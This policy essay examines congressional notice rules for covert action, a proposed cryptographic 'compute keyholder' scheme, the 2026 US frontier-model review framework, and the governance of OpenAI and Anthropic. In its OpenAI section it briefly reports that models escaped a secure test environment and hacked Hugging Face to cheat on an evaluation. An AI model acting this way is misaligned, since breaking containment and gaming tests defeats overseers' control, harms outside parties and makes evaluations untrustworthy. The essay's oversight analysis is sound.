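In 1974, after revelations about secret CIA operations, Congress barred the agency from spending money on them unless the president found each one important and reported it. The reports went to as many as eight committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*. A 1980 law cut the number of committees to two and required advance notice.

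The exception for eight leaders came out of the failed attempt that year to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Carter had told the committees only afterward because he feared a leak. Most members understood, but the Senate committee's chairman, Birch Bayh, suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know."

The bill in the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1980 report stated that an operation could begin without the intelligence committees' approval, and the law still allows this. After *Chadha*, Congress could not give the committees a binding veto even if it wanted to.

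The committees still have some influence over funding. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a reserve that Congress refills each year, so members who object can try to block the next refill. By then the action has begun, and they must persuade colleagues who may not know about it. Control over funding would work even less well for compute, because a government that already owned a data center could start a new AI job there for little more than the cost of electricity.

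Members of Congress can also threaten to make secrets public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But colleagues can punish a member who reveals secrets, and doing so may endanger people. Private objections sometimes work too. Representative Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House committee, said he once got a policy changed by complaining to President George W. Bush.

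### The Iran arms sales

In the mid-1980s the Senate committee had an informal agreement with the CIA's director, William Casey, about what he would report. In 1986 they added a promise that he would give advance notice whenever an ongoing operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time. The Congressional Research Service (2006) notes that this promise reportedly came several months after President Reagan signed a finding on January 17 authorizing missile transfers to Iran, which Casey was hiding from the committee.

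Reagan wanted to free Americans held by pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon, and in the finding he ordered Casey not to tell Congress. Members found out in November, more than nine months later, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. By then Iran had the missiles, kidnappers in Lebanon had taken three more Americans, and officials had used profits from the sales to fund rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had banned military aid to them. Advance notice would have let Congress object before the missiles left, though it might not have stopped Reagan, who was already acting against the advice of his secretaries of state and defense.

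Reagan had also signed a finding in December 1985 that retroactively approved CIA help with an earlier shipment. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the finding.

In 1990, Congress tried to prevent a repeat, but President George H. W. Bush refused to sign the bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that he mainly objected to a sentence that defined covert action to include any request that a foreign government or private citizen carry one out. The 1991 law dropped that approach and required findings to disclose outside help. It also required written findings and banned retroactive ones.

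Congress and Bush never settled how long a president could wait to give notice. The lawmakers who negotiated the final bill thought "timely" meant within a few days. Bush wrote that he expected to give notice that quickly but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a president withheld notice for more than a few days. The deadline might therefore depend, in a dispute, on whether an official was willing to quit.

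### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international calls and emails without a court order if it believed a participant was linked to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected phone and email records in bulk, such as who had contacted whom and when. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014), a memorandum by the senator's current and former aides, describes a public hearing a year later. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, asked the intelligence committees to find out where Americans wanted the line between security and liberty. At the time, 13 of the 15 senators and 18 of the 20 House members on those committees didn't know the program existed.

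Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, learned of the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance program in January 2003, when he became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. After a second briefing on July 17, he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, to keep the contents from his own staff. Rockefeller explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult anyone who was. He wrote that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," but Cheney never replied.

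Tom Daschle, who led the Senate Democrats, had the same difficulty. Officials didn't let him take notes, bring staff or discuss what he had heard. "You don't even know what questions to ask," he told Newsweek in an interview that Kalven (2006) quotes in *CNN's Ensor suggested Rockefeller was disingenuous in criticism of administration briefings*.

Rockefeller published the letter in December 2005, days after The New York Times revealed the program. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, accused him of "feigning helplessness," according to The Washington Times (2005). Roberts remembered no objection at the briefings they had attended together, and said Rockefeller had often expressed support for the program to Cheney. Cheney also recalled that nobody in the meetings had objected, and treated the letter as Rockefeller's attempt to protect himself, according to The Hill's *Cheney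 Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*.

Roberts and Cheney may be right about the meetings, and Rockefeller could have pressed harder. But neither Roberts nor Cheney answered the letter's main complaint, that members couldn't get advice on what they heard. Without that advice, members' silence is poor evidence that a program is lawful or useful.

The exception for eight leaders may not have applied. According to Secrecy News, Dennis Blair, President Obama's choice for director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee in 2009 that the surveillance program was not a covert action, so officials should not have limited notice in this way. The Congressional Research Service also found that officials often told only the four committee leaders about sensitive matters, although neither the law nor committee rules appear to provide for this. The first briefings on the NSA program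 went to those four.

### The lawyers who refused to sign

Lawyers who understood the surveillance program raised the objection that changed it. For more than a year and a half, one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions defending the program without his supervisor's knowledge. Yoo's successors found serious flaws in his opinions, and in March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify part of the program as legal.

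The White House called in the Gang of Eight on March 10. Officials later claimed that the leaders had agreed the program should continue, but Rockefeller, Daschle and Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, denied it. No public official record of the meeting exists to settle the dispute.

Bush renewed the program the next day without Comey's signature. About a week later, with senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign, he ended the NSA's bulk collection of email records under his own authority. Comey's signature had seemed to be required, but the program could run without it, and his refusal had an effect only because of the threatened resignations. If a cryptographic lock had required his signature, the collection would have stopped at once, whether or not he was right about the law.

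### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after investigators exposed decades of spying on Americans. The chief justice alone chooses its 11 judges, who already have life tenure on ordinary federal courts, for terms of up to seven years. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government must usually show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target is not told of the request and has no lawyer there to oppose it.

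The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications from 1979 through 2012, or about one in 3,000, according to the Justice Department's annual reports. That rate understates the court's scrutiny, because officials usually submitted a draft first. If a judge or the court's legal staff found a problem, officials could change or withdraw the request before it became a formal application. When Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, had the court track these changes for three months in 2013, its questions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

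The federal courts now publish their own count of surveillance requests to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, including drafts that the government dropped after a judge signaled a refusal. In 2017 the court received 1,614 requests and changed or refused 29% of them. It modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26, fewer than 2%, in full.

These figures don't show that the judges caught the worst requests. The court approved four applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. A judge who hears from only one side can ask for more evidence, but may not suspect that any has been left out.

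An approval rate also counts a wiretap on one person the same as an order affecting millions. Four months after Bush ended the bulk collection of email records, the government got the court's permission to resume it. In 2006 the court also let the NSA collect phone records in bulk. No judge wrote a full explanation of the phone program's legal basis until 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked one of the orders. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the program, which judges whom the president couldn't fire had approved for years.

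Since 2015, Congress has required the court to keep a list of at least five outside advocates with security clearances and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge explains why that would be inappropriate. The government must also review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as it can.

The advocates have made some difference. In 2018 a judge who had heard from them ruled that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans broke the law, and an appeals panel largely agreed. But advocates can't appeal on their own, and they mostly argue about law, while the errors in the Page applications were factual. Compute keyholders would probably face the same problem, because a government that wanted AI agents to compile files on journalists could describe the agents as a system for finding foreign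 spies.

### Late and partisan notice in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Trump administration told Republican leaders in advance about its air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, but the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees learned of the strikes only afterward. In October one of them, Senator Mark Warner, complained that officials had briefed only Republican senators on the legal case for attacking suspected drug boats. Congress got no advance notice of the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said this was because Congress tended to leak.

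These were military operations, so the rules for covert action didn't apply. Still, they show how easily an administration can inform its allies and leave out its opponents when it doesn't expect a penalty.

In June 2026 Senate Democrats let an important surveillance authority lapse, according to ABC News' *Emboldened Senate Democrats block even bipartisan bills in hardball approach* (2026). *Hakeem Jeffries Finally Finds a Spine* (Sledge, 2026) says centrist Democrats opposed renewing it because Trump had appointed Bill Pulte as intelligence chief. Trump then held up the confirmation of his own nominee to head the intelligence agencies, disrupting the Senate's efforts to renew the authority, according to AP's *Trump delays his own national intelligence nominee, fueling tension with fellow Republicans* (2026).

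The Democrats could do this only because the authority had an expiry date. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so 41 senators can prevent a renewal. An expiry date on the government's authority to run secret AI programs would give a minority the same power without conflicting with *Chadha*. But the minority could also use that power to stop useful programs in a quarrel over one appointment.

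Democrats won both chambers in November, so the president's opponents will chair both intelligence committees from January. Curlee (2026), in *After Good Faith*, urges the new Congress to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies. Opposition control should strengthen oversight, but compute would be easiest to abuse when the president's own party controls Congress, so the minority needs rights that don't depend on winning an election.

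### An equivalent for compute

A law on secret compute requests should apply to any use above a certain size, whatever the government calls it. If the rules covered only covert action, officials could avoid them by describing a program as intelligence gathering.

The Gang of Eight could receive the requests, as long as each party's members had their own technical and legal advisers with security clearances. Advisers may also be harder to persuade than the members. Diane Roark, who worked for the House committee until 2002, recalled in Frontline's *United States of Secrets* that she had argued the NSA program was unethical, illegal and unconstitutional.

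Leaks are the usual objection to telling more people a secret, but a few more add little risk when many already know it. Hayden explained the NSA program to 80 or 90 employees in a conference room at a time when no committee staff could hear about it. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 57% with 85 people and 59% with four technical advisers added. A political opponent may be more likely to leak than an NSA employee, but that is a reason to punish leaks and only a weak reason to leave the opposition uninformed.

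To prevent another Iran-Contra affair, the AI chips could stay locked until they had a time-stamped receipt showing that members of Congress from both parties had received the request. A computer would issue the receipt automatically, so no member could block the program by refusing to sign. A president might still claim a constitutional right to withhold notice, but would have to argue for it before the program ran.

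Members would then need time to object. If the law imposed a seven-day wait on every secret request, any of the eight could send a written objection to the keyholders, who would have to answer it in writing before they signed. This should be constitutional under *Chadha*, because the objection wouldn't block anything by itself. It would put each member's position on record, and a similar record might have prevented the argument over what the leaders said in March 2004. An outside advocate could also question officials about the facts and check a sample of completed jobs against what the government had said those jobs would do.

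| Requirement | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared technical and legal staff | Little, if they work during the seven-day wait | A few more people know |
| Equal access for the minority party | None | Opponents could leak for political advantage |
| Receipt before the chips unlock | Minutes, plus the time to write a proper request | Notice can't wait until after the operation |
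| Seven days for objections | A week, except in emergencies | Objections and replies create more secret documents |
| Outside advocate | Several days for a difficult request | At least one person outside government knows |
| Publication after about eight years | None for the operation | Some old methods and targets become public |

A week is too long to wait during a cyberattack. The law could let emergency work start as soon as the keyholders signed and the receipt arrived, but require the chips to lock again after 48 hours unless the keyholders had considered any objections. Some harm can happen in two days, so the exception should cover defending computer systems but not surveillance of people.

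None of this would help much if all eight members liked the program, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy liked nuclear power. Voters would then have to judge the members later, from published records. The government should publish new interpretations of the law within months, because they seldom reveal a target. The requests, objections and replies could wait about eight years. A president who controlled the release could delay it forever, as could officials who preferred to keep their rules unpublished, like those behind the government's 2026 framework for testing AI models. The law should therefore make publication automatic. To keep a document secret for longer, the government should have to persuade a judge each time, with an outside advocate arguing the other side.

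## The US government's reviews of frontier AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US government began deciding when companies could release their most capable AI models, under rules it has refused to publish. No other authority has come as close to being able to stop frontier AI. In June the government took two models offline worldwide, with ninety minutes' notice to their developer.

The government reviews finished models and can restrict their export. Unlike a lock on chips, this power doesn't require a company to get cryptographic approval to run a data center or train a new model. There are also no separate keyholders, since all the officials known to be involved work for the president.

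### From a voluntary order to a "green light"

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was good enough at hacking to be dangerous. Just Security reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug." In May, President Trump withdrew a draft executive order hours before he was to sign it, because of concerns that the order could slow American companies in their race with China.

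He signed a later version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before releasing it. The order said it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

Ten days later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive covering Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from Americans. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government had apparently acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold for danger, relying on a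 report from Amazon of a "jailbreak," a way around a model's safety limits.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organizations. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" whose names it had given to officials. Stratfor reports that OpenAI complied but didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default." The department lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, and both models were back on July 1. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

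Formally, a company can still release a model without asking the government. But companies had just seen Anthropic lose two products in ninety minutes, so they had good reason to wait for permission. The default had changed from release to delay without Congress changing the law. An advisory panel on compute could gain a veto in the same way if the government had another way to punish companies that ignored the panel's advice.

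### Who decides, and on what criteria

The administration finished its framework for these reviews around August 1. The public knows its contents mostly from Axios reports, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarizes. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it apparently doesn't define those capabilities clearly. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with restricted access, even for the company's own employees.

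| | Voluntary review | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials from several parts of the administration | The Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Criteria | A classified benchmark and a loosely defined risk to national security | None published for AI models |
| Speed | Up to 30 days | Ninety minutes to comply in June |
| Appeal | None known | Courts, but with limited powers of review |

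Having several offices conduct the review may bring in more expertise, but it adds little independence. The offices all answer to one president, so they could act as a bloc, like the five keyholders appointed by a single majority.

The legal basis for the June action was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that foreigners who can use a model have only potential access to any sensitive information it might produce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access doesn't count as an export. The bureau could have tried to restrict the model files directly, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have covered them.

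Anthropic would have had trouble appealing the export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that an official broke the Constitution or had no legal power to act at all, but such a case could easily take longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

The Constitution might require more if courts decide that a model's output is protected speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films before they could be shown. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, prove that the film is unprotected, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Courts haven't settled whether these safeguards apply to AI models, but they would still be a sensible minimum for compute keyholders, at least when the keyholders refuse a private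 company.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies in August for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. It sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. To argue for a fast answer, it cited a 2006 case in which a judge ordered officials to speed up their handling of a request about the legal basis for President Bush's warrantless surveillance.

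The White House science office soon released 132 pages. According to the AI researcher Gary Marcus, the redactions left almost nothing to read. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. But the administration declined to produce the key documents anyway, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of October 30, four days before the midterm elections, it withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them:

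- The framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.
- Another 46 pages, mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release.

Even without the documents, the list shows that officials were choosing who got early access about five weeks before they finished the rules, since the messages about trusted partners begin on June 25. Oddly, the only record listed on legal authority is a draft order, though the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy didn't sue, may have a fuller opinion.

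Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold these records.

### Reasons for secrecy and speed

In August an unnamed White House official said the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." By October the government was arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." The exemption it cited applies only to classified records, so either officials classified the framework after August or the unnamed official was wrong. The June order called for classifying only the method for measuring a model's capabilities.

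The government has good reasons to hide that method. If the exact test were public, companies could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities most worried American officials. The government also says it drew the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing the partners' names might show hackers which banks or power companies didn't yet have the model to help find their own weaknesses.

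But these reasons don't justify hiding the whole framework. Officials could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and whether a company can reply to the evidence, without publishing any test questions. Several large companies have already seen the details. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part.

The case for speed is stronger. If a public model can help people break into hospitals or power stations, each day of discussion gives them more time to use it. The administration also wants to avoid holding American companies back. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration presents the framework as a balance between keeping the country's lead in AI and protecting critical infrastructure. A 30-day limit serves both aims if officials keep to it.

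An emergency justifies stopping a model quickly, but not keeping it offline for 18 days without a public explanation. A law could let one official halt a release immediately, then require a judge or an independent panel to confirm the decision within a few days. The people who authorize the use of frontier compute could follow the same procedure to stop a job that is already running.

### The Commerce Department's testing center

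The government has a specialist body for testing frontier AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a small division of the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House was gaining influence over CAISSI. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISSI had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

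In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier.

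The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. It also said the president would ensure continued American leadership "for the benefit of the American people."

Critics of the new arrangement worry that officials could soften or suppress the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen. A test result is more useful if the people who can stop a model read it, but the public can't rely on it if they can also change it or keep it secret.

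CAISSI could give its results to the White House and to congressional leaders of both parties at the same time, and publish a version without the dangerous details soon afterward. Officials could still ignore a warning, but they would find it harder to deny receiving it. Compute keyholders would need similar access to test results, because a president who controlled their only source of technical advice could influence their votes without threatening anybody.

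### Objections from left and right

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the reviews a "de facto involuntary licensing" system on June 26. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. If that was true, publishing the rules wouldn't have helped in June, because none existed. The finished framework may have fixed this, but outsiders can't check. Before Trump signed the order, the free-market James Madison Institute had described the plan under discussion as "effectively requiring government sign-off before release."

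The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, agrees that the government has created a licensing system in practice, but it is more worried about favoritism. Because the trusted partners are secret, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts when it took the company's models offline, so people had reason to wonder about its motives.

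In October, the article's author, Adam Conner, made a related case in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on Lawfare, a website about national security law. He pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had read it, or whether a company could share a model with other governments. Conner wrote both articles, so they shouldn't count as separate voices. In September, Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported on a letter from more than two dozen groups on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. That letter and the Foundation for American Innovation's criticism are better evidence that the concern isn't partisan.

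Secrecy may also help the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed the rules. Google or OpenAI can ask the officials what they want, but a startup can't prepare for a review if its rules are secret. Another Just Security article argues that a voluntary scheme can strengthen both the companies and the White House, because the companies get a friendly regulator and the president gets influence over them that Congress never granted.

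The Just Security article that quoted Hassett praised the order for creating a government test that could show when a model had become dangerous, but objected that the reviews weren't mandatory. Its disagreement with those who think the order was a mistake matters for Congress, because critics who agree that the current system is bad want very different replacements.

### What the next Congress could do

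Several senators have written to the administration asking about the framework. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the Anthropic action and the GPT-5.6 delay, followed by a law that would let a president restrict a model temporarily. The president would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. Two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts at parts of such a law.

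After *Chadha*, Congress couldn't write the override so that one chamber or a committee could cancel a restriction. It could instead make every restriction expire after, say, 60 days unless a new law extended it, so the president would have to persuade Congress to keep it.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so hearings are much more likely. Committees will also have a better chance of getting the framework than Protect Democracy had, because they can issue subpoenas and agencies can't use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold records from Congress. The president could still claim executive privilege, which protects some confidential advice, and a court fight might last for much of the two-year Congress.

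Passing a law will be harder than getting documents. Trump could veto a bill that limited his control, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. They might do better by adding to a spending bill the president needed a narrow requirement, such as publishing the framework and CAISI's test results. Congress could also give CAISI more money on the condition that it resume publishing.

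### An elected president and hidden rules

The arrangement's best claim to legitimacy is its connection to voters. They chose Trump, he can direct and dismiss the officials who conduct the reviews, and nobody else can take the blame for their decisions. This is roughly the accountability that the majority in *Slaughter* wanted from presidential control. An insulated panel would have had a weaker mandate to take two models offline.

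But his election didn't give voters a choice about AI licensing. Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's AI order, which he said held back innovation, and the Center for American Progress considers Biden's requirements small compared with the new system. Voters could judge his party again in the midterms, but by then the government had refused to show them the rules. They could judge the visible results, such as Fable 5 disappearing for nearly three weeks, but they couldn't tell whether officials had a good reason or who had received a model that everyone else was waiting for.

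Output is hard to assess for the same reason. The June action may have prevented a serious cyberattack, or it may have interrupted many customers' work over a flaw that Anthropic could have fixed in an afternoon. The government hasn't published evidence either way. One weakness visible from outside is that the framework reportedly exempts open-source models, which no government can recall after release because anyone can copy their files.

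The arrangement does badly on throughput because it has no published criteria, no public reasons for decisions and no known way for a company or the public to contest them. Publishing the seven pages would help a great deal with few drawbacks, but it wouldn't supply the authority that only Congress can grant, for the reason Steffek gave about procedure in general.

The reviews could increase the risk of a coup, one of the dangers that compute keyholders are supposed to reduce. Under the June order, the government may have a new model to itself for up to 30 days, and researchers at Forethought feared that this kind of exclusive access could make a coup easier. If six companies each submitted two models a year, one after another, officials could have access to an unreleased model almost all the time. An agency outside the president's control, or a legislature with its own technical staff, would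 need access during the same 30 days to see how the government was using the model.

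## Insulated boards at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models the government held back in June, also have private overseers. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a small group of trustees picks most of Anthropic's directors. Voters didn't choose these overseers and can't remove them. The president can't fire them either, which might make them seem like good candidates to hold compute keys now that he can fire the heads of most federal agencies. However, OpenAI's board found in 2023 that its legal authority was of little use once employees and investors turned against it.

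### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a profit-seeking arm in 2019 because it needed far more money for chips and staff. The nonprofit's board kept full legal control and chose its own new members. Investors had no vote on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but they gave no examples.

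Investors pressed the board over the weekend to bring Altman back, but on Sunday night it named a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed their letter. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

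The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. It concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. It also found that the old directors had acted within their legal discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The finding that they acted lawfully is fairly credible because the firm was working for the board that replaced them.

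### Lack of legitimacy or lack of power

The board did worst on throughput legitimacy, which depends on how decisions are made and explained. Company law didn't require it to give Altman a hearing, but its directors had a stated duty to humanity and gave the public only one vague sentence of explanation. On output, they couldn't point to any harm they had prevented. Their input legitimacy was also weak because nobody outside the boardroom had chosen them, but that had been true for years, and the employees weren't asking for an election. Not being chosen by outsiders hurt the directors mainly because it left them without voters or members to defend them.

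Another reading is that the board lost because it lacked practical power. OpenAI was worth little without its staff and Microsoft's data centers, and the board controlled neither. Many employees also had a lot of money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. On this view, a careful explanation from the board would have changed very little.

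Both readings seem partly right. The board lost so quickly because employees could leave, and its silence helps explain why almost nobody took its side. If the board had explained in detail what Altman had done, a few hundred people might have stayed, which could have been enough to keep the company running.

A keyholder can refuse a request alone, whereas a board that replaces a chief executive needs hundreds of people to keep working for the new one. If the chips lock by default, they stay locked even if the whole staff resigns. But a lock on OpenAI's chips wouldn't have stopped its employees from doing the same work for Microsoft on unlocked ones, so one company's keyholders can restrain its staff only if rival companies have similar locks.

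### OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. State law makes attorneys general responsible for protecting charities' assets, so those of California and Delaware could have gone to court to block the change. They allowed it on several conditions:

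- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who were not on the company's board.
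- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that a special share would let the foundation keep choosing the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake.

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company board they are supposed to control, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the deal's first year. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

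The foundation has its own financial reason to favor growth. Its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a model lowered the value of that interest by 1%, the foundation would lose about 40 times what it gave away in 2025.

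The default also favors release. Altman, or someone he designates, decides on the advice of an internal group whether a model is safe enough, and the committee has to step in to stop a release. Some dangers arise before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. The committee can demand safer testing procedures, but halting a release would have come too late to prevent the hack. A lock on compute could apply earlier, when a company asks to train or test a model.

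The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware give OpenAI's arrangement its best claim to public authority. They don't review individual models, and people outside those states can't vote for them. But they forced a private company to accept conditions on who controls it that neither its employees nor its investors had asked for.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies the arrangement by the harm AI could do to people who have no dealings with the company. Customers and suppliers can negotiate over what they pay and receive, but the general public can't charge Anthropic for exposing it to a catastrophe. Ordinary company law makes directors answer to stockholders, so Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to someone else as well.

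The trust has five seats, and its members cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five members in 2023. Since then, trustees have served one-year terms and elected their own successors, though Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that they do so "in consultation with" the company. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original group. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the other members as Stubbs, the former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty.

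Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left Anthropic's trust in August to become an executive at the company, seven months after it announced his appointment as a trustee. There is no sign that he did the trust's work badly. But a trustee who may soon want a job at the company isn't fully free of financial interest in it, and barring trustees from such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust would help.

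Another former trustee is now at OpenAI. Christiano was one of Anthropic's original five trustees. A shortage of suitable people might also lead a compute scheme to draw several keyholders from the same circle.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before the sale, divides the votes among five classes of stock:

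| Who holds the votes | What they decide |
|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven founders (Class F) | 50.1% of the vote on the other three directors and most other stockholder matters |
| Public investors and other Class A holders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | A few specified matters |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

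The founders' share has no financial value, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

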